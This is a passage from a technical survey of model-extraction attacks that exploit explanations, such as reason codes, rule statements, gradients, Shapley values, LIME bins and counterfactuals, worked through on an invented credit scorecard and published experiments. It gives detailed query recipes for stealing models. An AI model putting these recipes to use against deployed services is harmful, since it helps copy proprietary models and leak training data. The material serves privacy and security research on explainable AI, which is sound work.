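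Reason codes add more information where the decision never changes. An applicant with no years in the job and a payment missed this month scores at most 100, so the lender declines every version of the application, and the labels alone reveal nothing about the weights. But the reason codes swap places when 28 per cent of the applicant's credit is unused, and unused credit drops off the list above 40 per cent. Eleven declined applications are enough to find both points and, from them, both ratios.

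The scorecard in this example attack is invented, and there seems to be no published experiment that extracts a model from real reason codes. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the wider field, describes extraction attacks that use feature-based explanations or counterfactuals. The feature rankings in *Cutpurse* resemble an ordered list of reasons, but they come from LIME and SHAP.

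### When the assumptions fail

A relied on a linear score, one code per feature, known best values and the freedom to file any application she liked. Some of these conditions matter less than you might expect.

Suppose the lender compares applicants with the average person who just passes, whose values in the earlier example were (8, 12, 76). A's letter lists unused credit and then years in the job. The two reasons swap places when her unused credit reaches 52 per cent, where she loses 24 points on each. If she assumes that the comparison is with the maximum, she will divide 48 percentage points by six years and get 8:1 instead of 6:1. She can avoid this error with a second search. With five years in the job instead of four, the swap comes at 58 per cent, so one year offsets six percentage points whatever the reference point is. This works only if the reference point is the same for everyone.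 When Sudjianto and Burakov compare an applicant with passing applicants who have similar payment histories, the reference point changes with the applicant, and the difference between two searches no longer isolates the weight.

Grouping several features under one code is a bigger obstacle. If the lender adds the losses on unused credit and the missed payment and reports them together as "credit history", A's letter lists credit history first and her job second, however much credit she leaves unused, because the missed payment alone loses her more points than her job does. An attacker who can choose every input can avoid this by setting one feature in the group to its best value. If a test applicant has no years in the job and 24 months since the last missed payment, the group's loss comes entirely from unused credit. The codes then swap when unused credit is at 40 per cent, which gives 6:1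 again, and the score is still only 112.

Putting the codes in alphabetical order hides even less. A can no longer see the swap at 52 per cent, but she can see unused credit leave the list after 64 per cent. If she varies the months instead, the missed payment leaves the list after 12 months, the point at which 12 months and six years lower the score equally. These two searches recover all the ratios. Alphabetical order hides the weights completely only if the list always contains the same codes, for instance because it names every feature.

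An attacker who collects other people's letters cannot choose the inputs but can still combine the inequalities. Suppose applicant D, with values (1, 18, 50), is declined, and the letter lists years in the job first and unused credit second. An attacker who has D's and A's letters and knows both applicants' values can work out that a year is worth between 5.6 and 10 percentage points and a month between 2.1 and 3.75. Each new letter adds more linear inequalities, so the linear programs that Otto and colleagues use for verdicts would work here too.

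The assumption that the score is linear matters most. Suppose each month beyond the twelfth since a missed payment earns two extra points. A now loses 72 points on the missed payment, and the swap with unused credit comes at 28 per cent. She would read this as 4.5 percentage points per month, which is an average over the 16 months she is short. The true figure is 3 before the twelfth month and 5 after it. She can trace the whole curve by repeating the search from other starting months, provided each feature adds its points independently. When features interact, a curve measured on one applicant can be wrong for another.

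If the codes come from a simpler stand-in model, their order reveals the stand-in's weights. The regression that McBurnett and colleagues used as a stand-in for the Equifax network gave scores from 348 to 563 to consumers whom the network scored at 400, so an attacker who reconstructed the regression perfectly would still misjudge many cases.

### Answers that identify the rule

Some services decide by a set of rules and report which rule applied. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a small decision tree and returns the applicable rule's number with every decision.

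- Rule 1: missed payment less than 12 months ago, less than 60 per cent of credit unused: decline.
- Rule 2: missed payment less than 12 months ago, at least 60 per cent unused: review.
- Rule 3: missed payment at least 12 months ago, less than three years in the job: decline.
- Rule 4: missed payment at least 12 months ago, at least three years in the job: approve.

Tramèr and colleagues designed the path-finding attack for this situation. It needs an identifier for the leaf, or end point of the tree, that an input reaches, and here the rule number is that identifier.

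The attacker starts with any application, such as A's, which falls under rule 1, and tries the lowest and highest value of each feature in turn. A stays under rule 1 with either zero or ten years in the job. Because a leaf of a tree is a box in the space of inputs, all the values in between also fall under rule 1, and the attacker doesn't need to test them. With 24 months since the missed payment, she moves to rule 4, and bisection places the split at 12 months. With 100 per cent unused, she moves to rule 2, and bisection places that split at 60 per cent. After 17 queries, the attacker has all the conditions of rule 1. The attacker then repeats the search from the applications just across each split until no unexplored rule remains.

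Verdicts alone would sometimes fail to reveal a split. Someone with two years in the job who is otherwise like A is also declined under rule 1. If 24 months had passed since the missed payment, that person would be declined under rule 3 instead. An attacker who saw only the verdicts would conclude that no split lies between the two cases.

BigML did not number its leaves, so Tramèr and colleagues identified each leaf by its predicted category and confidence value. The attack can't distinguish two leaves that share both values, so it can miss splits. The team tested it on eight public trees, and the four below show the range of results.

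| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Agreement on test data / uniform inputs | Queries | Agreement with incomplete inputs allowed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 100% / 100% | 101,057 | 100% / 100% | 29,609 |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 92.45% / 86.40% | 3,652 | 100% / 100% | 4,013 |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% / 100% | 42,324 | 99.70% / 100% | 21,808 |
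| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 100% / 100% | 1,722 | 100% / 100% | 1,150 |

In the basic attack, the copied spam tree agreed with the original on every uniformly drawn input but on only 87 per cent of real emails. The splits that the attack missed were probably in a small part of the input space that contains most real emails. Testing only on uniformly drawn inputs would have missed this failure, although it is usually the harder test.

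The last two columns show a variant that relies on BigML accepting inputs with missing values. The attacker first leaves every feature blank, which returns the value stored at the top of the tree, then fills in one feature at a time to see which ones move the input further down. BigML also returned a list of all features that appeared in the query or on the path through the tree, so the attacker could see which feature came next. This list may be the closest thing to a reason code that published extraction experiments have used. Tramèr and colleagues did not run the variant without the list, so we cannot tell how many of the saved queries are due to the list and how many to the incomplete inputs.

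They also ran the attack online, against a tree they had trained on the German Credit data and set up as a black-box model on BigML. Using a second account, they recovered the tree exactly, in about 17 minutes with complete inputs and under 11 minutes with incomplete ones. Path-finding still takes more queries than solving equations. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that it needs 66 to 317 queries per parameter, or 44 to 91 with incomplete inputs, and ranks it as the least efficient of the attacks it compares. Path-finding remains a common reference point, and *TrEEStealer* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a new attack on trees. Khouna and colleagues recover trees from counterfactuals instead of leaf identifiers.

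### Rule statements label whole regions

If the lender writes "declined because you missed a payment less than 12 months ago and leave less than 60 per cent of your credit unused", A learns all of rule 1 from a single query. She also knows that the lender will decline everyone else who meets both conditions.

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) study services that give reasons of this kind. They consider rule sets, which classify a case as positive (a denied loan, for example) if it meets every condition of at least one rule. Every decision tree can be written as a rule set. So can a scorecard whose points change in steps, because it can be converted into a tree that tests each feature in turn.

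On the invented scorecard, the lender could truthfully tell A that it declines everyone with at most four years in the job, at most eight months since a missed payment and at most 71 per cent of credit unused. The highest score in that group is 119. The statement reveals the decision on 3,240 of the 27,775 possible applications, more than a fifth of all those the lender declines. Only some of this is leakage. Anyone who knows that higher values never hurt an applicant could already infer from A's decline alone that the lender would also decline every applicant who is no better than her on any feature, which covers 1,845 applications.

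The limits in the statements can reveal the weights faster than the codes do. Suppose the lender always quotes the applicant's years in the job, the months since their last missed payment, and the highest percentage of unused credit that would still lead to a decline. For A, who has been in the job for four years and last missed a payment eight months ago, that limit is 71. If A had no years in the job, or had missed a payment this month, the limit would be 95. Four years in the job are therefore worth 24 percentage points, and so are eight months since a missed payment. Three declined applications are enough for the attacker to work out the threshold and the ratio of the weights for years, months and unused credit, which is 6:3:1 to within about 4 per cent.

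Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the form of the model and so has to search more broadly. This attacker counts how often each feature has appeared in the explanations and treats the most frequent ones as the most important. For each new explanation, the attacker moves one of the important features it mentions just past the stated limit and changes nothing else. If the statement reads "income at most $5,000", the next query has an income of $5,001. When a statement limits a feature from both sides, the attacker makes a query for each side. The attacker pools these queries and sends them in order, starting with those that change the most important features. For A, the method produces a query with 72 per cent unused, which takes her straight to review. Bisection needed six queries to find the same point after she had tried 100 per cent.

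The attacker also uses the explanations as part of the surrogate. If a new case meets the conditions of any statement collected so far, the surrogate returns "positive", and a trained model handles the remaining cases. This is reliable only if the statements are true. Zhong and colleagues tested this with LIME, whose explanations can look like rules but are only approximations. When they applied LIME's conditions as exact rules, they wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the negative cases in a credit dataset from FICO, 16 per cent in the German Credit data and 3 per cent in a small loan dataset. The target's own rules wrongly flagged none.

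In the main experiments on these three datasets, the attacker had 2,000 queries and retrained the surrogate after every 50. Moving features just past the stated limits usually uncovered more of the positive cases than choosing random queries outside the known regions or using a standard active-learning method. On the FICO and German data, an attacker who received the complete matching rule generally built a better surrogate than one who received a version narrowed by extra conditions, which is the proposed defence. The difference was less clear on the loan dataset, which has only 480 cases. The narrowed statements sometimes helped the attacker hardly more than no explanation, so most of the leakage in those runs came from the breadth of the complete rules.

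Zhong and colleagues left Shapley values out of the comparison because a list of important features doesn't show how the classifier would decide any case but the applicant's own. The same is true of a single reason code, so it reveals much less than a rule. But someone who can compare many ordered lists may still work out the weights behind them, as the search on the scorecard showed.

### Theory: learning from feature feedback

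A small branch of learning theory studies how much faster someone can learn a rule when every correction comes with a reason. It assumes a helpful teacher and a willing student, but the mathematics applies equally when the teacher is a lender and the student is an attacker.

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, set up the problem as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner predicts the category of a new case and names an earlier case that seems similar. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right category and one feature that separates the two cases. For example, an attacker might predict that the four-rule lender will approve A because it approved someone with the same job history and unused credit. The lender would reply that it declines her because, unlike that person, she missed a payment less than 12 months ago.

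They assume that all cases fall into m groups, each with a single category, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different categories. A decision tree with m leaves always meets this condition, because any two leaves are separated by some question in the tree. Their algorithm keeps a list of tentative rules, and each mistake either starts a new rule or adds one condition to an existing rule. Each group starts at most one rule, and each rule has at most m conditions, so the algorithm makes at most m² mistakes. This limit doesn't depend on the number of available features, which could even be infinite. For the four-rule lender, the limit is 16 mistakes. In a small test with 101 animals in seven categories, one run of the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly.

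Learning rule sets of this kind from labels alone is computationally intractable in general. The feedback makes it tractable, but Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can do better than order m² in the worst case.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, analyse a version in which every case that no rule covers gets a default category, which is closer to a lender's list of grounds for refusal. With R rules of at most M conditions each, the best possible learner makes at most RM mistakes. The four-rule lender has two rules for declining, with two conditions each, so someone who only wants to know when it declines would make at most four mistakes. They also construct a problem that a learner can solve after a single mistake with feature feedback, but for which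 there is no limit on the number of mistakes with labels alone. This is an extreme case built for a proof, but it shows that there is no general limit on how much a reason can add to a verdict.

These limits do not apply directly to decline letters. They are limits on the number of mistakes, but an attacker uses up a query even when the prediction is correct. The teacher also compares the case with one the learner chose, whereas a lender chooses its own reference point. Most importantly, the teacher's feature is a complete test, such as "missed a payment less than 12 months ago", while a reason code would include the missed payment but not the 12 months. The theory therefore fits rule statements better than reason codes.

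A result in Sabato (2022), *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, gives an idea of how much false reasons would slow an attacker down. Sabato lets the teacher give up to k false answers, each with a wrong category, a misleading feature or both. Her algorithm makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes, so each false answer raises that limit by m. If the four-rule lender (m = 4) gave five false answers, the limit would rise from 12 mistakes to 32.

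## Gradients and feature attributions

An attribution gives the sizes of an applicant's losses as well as their order, so an attacker can sometimes calculate the weights directly. The gradient of a linear score reveals everything about the rule except the thresholds, but a feature ranking from LIME or SHAP may be no more useful to an attacker than choosing features at random.

### Weights from one or two responses

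Suppose the lender returns the gradient of the score with every decision. Applicant A submits her real values, (4, 8, 40), and gets back "decline" and the gradient (6, 3, 1). When the score is a weighted sum, it rises with each feature at a rate equal to that feature's weight, so A now knows all three weights exactly.

She still doesn't know where review begins, because the lender could add 50 points to every score and every threshold without changing the gradient. The search on unused credit finds that point with seven more queries, for a total of eight, compared with 17 from labels alone, and her weights are exact. If the lender also returned the score, the gradient would save her only three queries, because a gradient over d features replaces d extra score queries. The saving is much larger for a photograph, which has far more features than a form with three boxes.

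Gradients are useful only where the model is smooth. On a scorecard whose points change in steps, a tiny change to an input usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and A learns nothing from it. The same is true of decision trees.

Shapley values work on both kinds of scorecard. On the invented one, switching the years in the job from a reference value r to the applicant's value x changes the score by 6 × (x − r), whatever the other features are, so averaging over the orders of switching makes no difference. SHAP usually averages over a sample of background cases instead of using a single reference. For a feature with weight w, value x and background mean m, this gives

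φ = w × (x − m).

Suppose the lender's background cases average five years in the job, 11 months since a missed payment and 48 per cent of credit unused. A doesn't know these averages. She requests Shapley values for her own application and for a second application with every feature increased by one.

| Application | Years in job | Months since missed payment | Percentage of credit unused |
|---|---|---|---|
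| (4, 8, 40) | −6 | −9 | −8 |
| (5, 9, 41) | 0 | −6 | −7 |
| Difference | 6 | 3 | 1 |

When she subtracts, the unknown averages cancel, leaving the weights. Any second application would work if it differed from hers on every feature, but she would then divide each difference by the change in that feature. She can also work out the averages, and so learn something about the lender's data as well as its rule. For example, a value of −6 with a weight of 6 puts her one year below the mean, so the mean is five. She needs nine queries in total, including the seven for the threshold.

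If the lender reported her losses relative to the maximum (36, 48 and 60 points), she could find the weights from one response. She knows the best possible values, so she could divide 36 by six years, 48 by 16 months and 60 by 60 percentage points.

The formula can fail in practice because it assumes that SHAP explains the score itself. If the service explains a probability, which is a curved function of the score, the effect of a year depends on the other features and the subtraction is only approximate. Some versions of SHAP also share credit among correlated features, so a feature's Shapley value no longer depends on its weight alone. Software that estimates the values from samples adds random error, whose effect A could reduce by choosing a second application further from her own.

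A scorecard with curves or steps takes more queries but is still easy to recover if each feature adds its points independently. A feature's Shapley value is then its points at the submitted value minus its average points over the background cases, so every response gives one entry in each feature's points table. The lender accepts 101 values for unused credit and fewer for the other two features, so 101 well-chosen applications out of the 27,775 possible would fill in all three tables, up to an unknown constant in each. This method does not work if the features interact.

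### Finding the neurons of a small network

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that gradients can also reveal a neural network with one hidden layer. Their target has h ReLU neurons:

f(x) = c₁ × max(v₁·x, 0) + … + c_h × max(v_h·x, 0)

Here vᵢ contains the incoming weights of neuron i, and cᵢ is the weight on its output. Each neuron adds cᵢvᵢ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. The gradient therefore stays constant until a neuron switches, then jumps by that neuron's cᵢvᵢ.

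The gradient of the lender's scorecard shows the same jump if each month beyond the twelfth since a missed payment earns two extra points. An applicant with no years in the job and no unused credit scores at most 96 and is always declined, so the labels can't reveal the extra points. But the gradient is (6, 3, 1) at eight months and (6, 5, 1) at 24, and the difference, (0, 2, 0), is the neuron's contribution. Four more queries, at 16, 12, 14 and 13 months, show that the neuron switches on after month 12.

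The general attack works as follows.

1. Choose a random straight line through the space of inputs.
2. Bisect along the line, comparing gradients instead of verdicts, until two points are very close together but have different gradients. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives cᵢvᵢ for one neuron, except that its sign may be wrong.
3. Continue along the line until all h neurons have turned up.
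4. Ask for the network's numerical output at 2h more inputs and solve a set of linear equations for the signs.

Each search takes on the order of log h queries, because more neurons mean smaller gaps between the switching points. The total is on the order of h log h. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d, so extracting a network that reads 784 pixels takes no more queries than extracting one that reads 100, if both have the same number of neurons. An attacker who sees only numerical outputs needs on the order of dh queries. Milli and colleagues also adapted their attack to this case by estimating each gradient from nearby outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by about d.

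The proof requires that no neuron's incoming weights are a linear combination of the others'. The network therefore can't have more neurons than inputs, so the invented lender's could have at most three. The proof also covers only one hidden layer, and the paper leaves deeper networks as an open question. Even so, extraction is much easier with gradients than with verdicts. The hard-label attacks described earlier needed billions of queries to recover networks with fewer than 100 neurons, partly because the attacker had to work out which neuron caused each bend. An attacker who sees gradients can identify the neuron immediately from the size and direction of the jump.

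### What gradients added in experiments

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used ordinary training. They sent images to the target, recorded its predictions and gradients, and trained a surrogate to match both. Its training error was

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ × (error on the predictions),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and λ sets the balance between the two parts. For comparison, they trained another surrogate on predictions alone. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

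| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, same accuracy as the target | 1 | 784 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network, 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, same type of network | 100 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 and ResNet-18, 75% accuracy | about a tenth as many | (baseline) |

The saving shrank from roughly a thousandfold on the simplest model to tenfold on VGG11 and ResNet-18, two much larger image networks. Only the gradients differed between the two attackers, so this is a fairly clean measurement of how much extra information the gradients leak, although it measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

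Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise. With ten gradient queries, the attacker's copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent from 10,000 prediction queries. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 50 per cent and 11 per cent, the latter being close to guessing among ten categories.

The saving from gradients also depended on whether the attacker knew the type of network. It was still a hundredfold when the attacker used a two-layer model to copy a one-layer model, but only about tenfold at first when the attacker used a one-layer model to copy a two-layer model. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

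Services rarely return raw gradients, because the resulting pictures look noisy. SmoothGrad is commonly used to reduce the noise. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Milli and colleagues found that smoothed gradients were practically as useful to an attacker as raw ones, even with smoothing settings chosen to give the clearest pictures. On the invented scorecard, smoothing couldn't protect the lender, because the gradient is (6, 3, 1) at every input and averaging leaves it unchanged.

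### Extraction without any data

Random noise is a poor substitute for real images, so a data-free attack trains a second network, the generator, to produce inputs on which the surrogate and the target still give different outputs. Training the generator requires knowing how the target's output would change if the input changed slightly. DFME, an earlier data-free attack, estimates this change with extra queries. *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack that uses the gradient explanation instead.

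Oksuz and colleagues report in their survey that the 2024 version of MEGEX reached 81.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while DFME used 20 million when the MEGEX researchers reran it. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61 per cent. At Google's 2016 price, 2.5 million queries would cost $1,250 and 20 million would cost $10,000. The 2021 version of MEGEX used six-sevenths as many queries as DFME and three-eighths as many as MAZE, another data-free attack, and it brought no gain on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The 2024 version's eightfold saving over DFME may therefore not carry over to other settings.

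The 2021 experiments used only plain gradients. *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022), a follow-up in Japanese, develops an attack on Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The attack was found to need more exact gradients as the classification task gets harder. Processing the gradients could therefore hinder a data-free attack on a difficult image classifier, even though it made no practical difference in Milli and colleagues' experiments. Such processing would not protect the lender, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the reference. On a linear score this gives weight times distance, as Shapley values do, so two responses again reveal the weights.

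### Training a surrogate to copy the explanation

An attacker can train a surrogate on other explanations in the same way. If the service marks the parts of an image that influenced its answer, the surrogate can learn to reproduce both the answer and the marks. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (2024) describes such an attack, which minimises both a classification error and an explanation error. The explanation error can still correct the surrogate when it gives the right answer because of the wrong part of the image.

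Oksuz and colleagues cover three attacks of this kind by Yan and various co-authors. DTMEA provides the clearest evidence because Yan's team compared training with and without explanations in the same design. Explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are easier, so surrogates trained on predictions alone probably had less room to improve.

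*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* introduces DMEAE, which combines this idea with a generator so that the attacker needs no data. DMEAE uses LIME or Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image. It did better than DFME and another data-free attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations because the attacks may differ in other ways.

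The third attack, XaMEA, also works against services that return no explanations. Attackers generate their own explanations and train on those, which keeps part of the advantage. At least some of the improvement in these attacks therefore doesn't depend on the service's explanations.

### AUTOLYCUS: using explanations to choose queries

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes an attacker who uses explanations only to help choose which input to submit next, not to solve for weights or to train the surrogate to reproduce them. This approach suits LIME and SHAP, which work with any type of model. The main targets were models often used on tabular data: decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent) and k-nearest neighbours (which classifies an input using the labels of the most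 similar known cases).

The attacker knows the type of model, the possible verdicts and the range of each feature. The attack then proceeds in five steps.

1. Start with a few realistic cases, called seeds, for each verdict. In the main experiments there was one seed per verdict for LIME and five for SHAP.
2. Submit a seed and record the verdict and the explanation.
3. Pick the k features that the explanation ranks highest, usually three, and create new cases by changing them, either one at a time or together.
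4. Put the new cases in a queue and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the query budget runs out. A cap on each verdict stops the most common one from filling the collection.
5. Train a surrogate of the same type on all the collected cases and their verdicts.

In step 3, how the attacker changes a feature depends on whether the explanations come from LIME or SHAP. By default, LIME reports the range, or bin, that each numerical feature falls in, for example "unused credit between 25 and 50 per cent". AUTOLYCUS moves the feature just past an edge of its bin. SHAP doesn't return bin edges, so the attacker moves the feature up or down by an amount chosen in advance, often about one standard deviation.

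Suppose the lender's LIME software has bin edges at 2, 5 and 8 years, 6, 12 and 20 months, and 25, 50 and 75 per cent unused credit. Starting from A's case, the attacker changes one feature at a time and tries 1 and 6 years, 5 and 13 months, and 24 and 51 per cent. The lender declines all six cases, with scores from 70 to 103. But the case with 51 per cent falls in the next bin, whose upper edge is 75, so the attacker next tries 76 per cent. That case scores 124 and goes to review. In two rounds the attacker has found cases on both sides of the decision boundary, although none of the bin edges lies on it.

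The main results compare AUTOLYCUS with attacks that aim for an exact copy. IWAL is an active-learning attack on decision trees.

| Dataset and target | AUTOLYCUS: queries | AUTOLYCUS: agreement on test data | Exact attacks: queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10 | 100% | 246 (path-finding), 361 (IWAL) |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100 | 100% | 644 (equation solving) |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 (equation solving) |
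| Adult Income, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 (path-finding), 244,188 (IWAL) |

These savings are smaller than they look. Iris has only 150 flowers, so the test set had about 22. On the Adult Income tree, AUTOLYCUS used far fewer queries, but its copy was wrong in about one case in 16, while the exact attacks made no errors on the test data. The figure of 1,485 queries also seems high for a two-class problem, since Tramèr and colleagues never needed more than 113 for a two-class logistic model.

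AUTOLYCUS also had clear failures. On the Nursery data, whose features are all categorical, agreement was around 91 per cent with LIME and 81 per cent with SHAP. On the Mushroom data, the SHAP version did hardly better than a surrogate trained only on the seeds, except for logistic regression. On the Adult Income logistic model, agreement never rose above 77 per cent when the attacker changed only the top-ranked feature, but it reached 95 per cent with five features. The attack could miss rare branches of a decision tree because neither a seed nor an explanation led to them. It was useless on images because a single pixel means very little.

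Oksuz and colleagues compared their attack, AUTOLYCUS, with published attacks and with a surrogate trained on the seeds without any queries. They did not run AUTOLYCUS without the explanations, so we can't tell from these results whether the explanations helped or whether moving away from realistic seeds would have worked just as well on its own.

### Testing the ranking and the bin edges separately

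*Cutpurse*, by Magara and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, makes the missing comparison by replacing the feature ranking and LIME's bin edges one at a time while leaving the rest of AUTOLYCUS unchanged.

They used six datasets: crop recommendations, incomes, breast tumours, nursery applications, mushrooms and handwritten digits recorded with a pen. They trained the same five kinds of model on each, giving 30 combinations. The query budget was 1,000, or 100 for the small tumour dataset. Magara and colleagues say that the AUTOLYCUS study trained many surrogates and reported the one that agreed best with the target on the test data, which makes the attack look stronger. They instead averaged over surrogates and repeated the main tests on ten splits of the data, retraining the target each time.

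The ranking made no overall difference. With SHAP, choosing the top-ranked features gave 0.16 percentage points less agreement than choosing features at random, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.77 to +1.35. With LIME the difference was −0.64 points, and the interval again included zero. Individual results varied a lot, and the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points on the mushroom decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 on the mushroom logistic model. The ranking may not have helped overall because a surrogate must also learn about features that matter elsewhere, and an attacker who keeps changing the most important ones collects little evidence about the rest. On the invented scorecard the ranking could not matter with k set to three, because the attacker would change every feature anyway.

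Using the bin edges instead of moving one unit from the current value raised agreement by 6.66 points on average, and by 15 to 41 points on the five crop models. In the scorecard example, an attacker moving one percentage point at a time would need 32 rounds to raise A's unused credit from 40 to 72, while using the bin edges took it past 72 in two. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from taking larger steps.

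### Why the attacker doesn't need the service's bin edges

By default, LIME puts the edges of its bins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its background data. If a quarter of the lender's background cases leave less than 25 per cent of their credit unused, one edge is at 25 per cent. The edges would not move if the lender doubled the weight of a year in the job, changed the thresholds or replaced the scorecard with a neural network. Oksuz and colleagues call these edges "decision boundaries", but they describe the applicants rather than the classifier's rule, and an attacker with data on similar applicants can estimate them.

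*Cutpurse* tests this on the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped. One attacker used the service's edges, and another calculated its own from separate data, a tenth of the original dataset. The service's edges gave 0.71 points less agreement on average, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.01, so they had no advantage. On the crop logistic model, the service's edges added 40.9 points and the attacker's own added 41.9.

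The attacker needed very little data for this. With one example of each crop, the attacker's own edges still added 40.7 points on that model. With one example of each digit, they added 12.9 points on the logistic model, compared with 18.6 from the service's edges. LIME also has a setting that uses the model's verdicts to place the edges. With that setting, two examples per verdict were still enough to come within about four points, above or below, of the results from the service's edges in the seven cases tested.

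The attacker's own edges work less well when the attacker has never seen some of the categories. Magara and colleagues removed the attacker's data on 11 of the 17 crops and six of the ten digits. The service's edges were then better in all eight combinations they tested, by 5.41 points on average, though the attacker's own edges still added 20.4 points over having none. Losing the starting examples did much more damage, lowering the result by about 20 points on its own.

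### An attack that requests no explanations

An attacker who needs neither the ranking nor the service's bin edges can do without explanations. The Cutpurse attack calculates bin edges from the attacker's own data and adds two search methods that AUTOLYCUS lacks.

The attack first creates varied cases by mixing values from known cases or changing some of them. It discards those too unlike the seeds and repeatedly selects the remaining case furthest from anything already in the collection. This reaches parts of the input space that small changes to the seeds would miss. The attack then bisects between pairs of seeds with different verdicts, starting from a case built partly from the bin edges. Finally, it explores outwards as AUTOLYCUS does, but chooses features at random and uses its own bin edges.

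The table shows average agreement over all 30 combinations.

| Attack | Choice of features | Bin edges | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration without explanations | Random | None | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS with edges withheld | Service's ranking | None | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Service's ranking | From the service | 76.3% |
| Exploration with homemade edges | Random | From the attacker's data | 76.8% |
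| Cutpurse | Random | From the attacker's data, with both search methods | 80.1% |

Comparing AUTOLYCUS with the attack in the top row suggests that explanations leak 7.5 percentage points of agreement, while comparing it with exploration from edges the attacker makes suggests about −0.5 points. The marginal-leakage formula holds the attacker's existing knowledge fixed, so the lower figure is the right one for an attacker who already has suitable data. An attacker with no data might still gain from the service's edges.

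Withholding the edges therefore doesn't protect the service from an attacker who adapts. On the crop logistic model, withholding them cut AUTOLYCUS's agreement from 80.4 to 39.5 per cent, but Cutpurse reached 91.6 per cent without asking for an explanation. On the four datasets with continuous features, Cutpurse was on average 16.3 points ahead of AUTOLYCUS with the edges withheld and about 7 points ahead with them available. On the two purely categorical datasets, it averaged 2.5 points behind AUTOLYCUS with the edges available, because a bin edge between two arbitrarily numbered categories has no meaning. It could also fall behind with only 100 queries, since its two extra searches may use more than half of them.

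The attacker in these experiments has considerable help. It knows the type of model, has realistic examples and receives a probability for every category, which Cutpurse uses to select its varied cases. Under these conditions, equation solving is a much better attack on a logistic model with two categories. The income data have 11 features, so about 12 unrounded probabilities should be enough to recover the model, whereas Cutpurse reached 86.4 per cent agreement on it with up to 1,000 queries.

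The result about SHAP is also limited, because AUTOLYCUS uses Shapley values only to rank features and ignores their sizes. Ranking A's Shapley values puts the missed payment first, unused credit second and the job third, but an attacker who uses the values themselves can calculate all three weights after a second response. Magara and colleagues did not test attacks that use the sizes, and they don't extend their conclusions to gradients, neural networks or other explanation methods.

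### How many times does the model run?

All these comparisons depend on what counts as a query. AUTOLYCUS and Cutpurse count a prediction and its explanation as one query, but producing the explanation can take far more computation than the prediction. To explain A's decline, LIME runs the lender's model on many altered copies of her application, 5,000 by default in its standard software for tabular data. At that setting, an attack with 1,000 explained queries would run the target model about five million times.

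Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features, with those in the subset set to the applicant's values and the rest kept at the reference values. Three features have eight subsets, and 30 features have more than a billion. Software designed for any type of model therefore samples the subsets, and it may repeat the calculation for many background cases. Faster methods exist for linear models and trees, so the computation needed for a SHAP explanation depends on the type of model as well as the number of features.

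An attacker who pays per request isn't charged for these extra runs, and a limit on requests doesn't count them. They do matter for judging how informative an explanation is. Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 labels on average to copy a two-class linear model. One LIME explanation with default settings uses about six times as many model runs, but the attacker receives only a short summary of the results.

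The gradient attacks compare more favorably when we measure computation. For a neural network, computing a gradient usually takes about as much work as a few predictions, regardless of the number of input features. Estimating the same gradient from predictions would take at least one extra prediction per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image.

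## Counterfactuals as points on the boundary

An applicant learns from a counterfactual where the verdict changes. If the lender tells applicant A that it would have sent her application to review with 72 per cent of her credit unused, she knows the verdict on (4, 8, 72). If the lender also guarantees that this is the smallest increase that would change the verdict, she knows that 71 per cent would still have meant a decline. Finding this out by bisection took eight queries.

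A counterfactual that changes several features at once can reveal much more, because the direction of the change may depend on the weights.

### How one answer can reveal the rule

Suppose the lender accepts fractions and returns the nearest input that avoids a decline, using Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Imagine a ball around A's point that grows until it touches the plane between decline and review. The line from A to the point of contact is perpendicular to the plane, and on a linear scorecard the weights give the perpendicular direction. The change is therefore some multiple t of (6, 3, 1). It has to earn 32 points, and it earns t × (36 + 9 + 1) = 46t, so t is 32/46, or about 0.696. The lender returns

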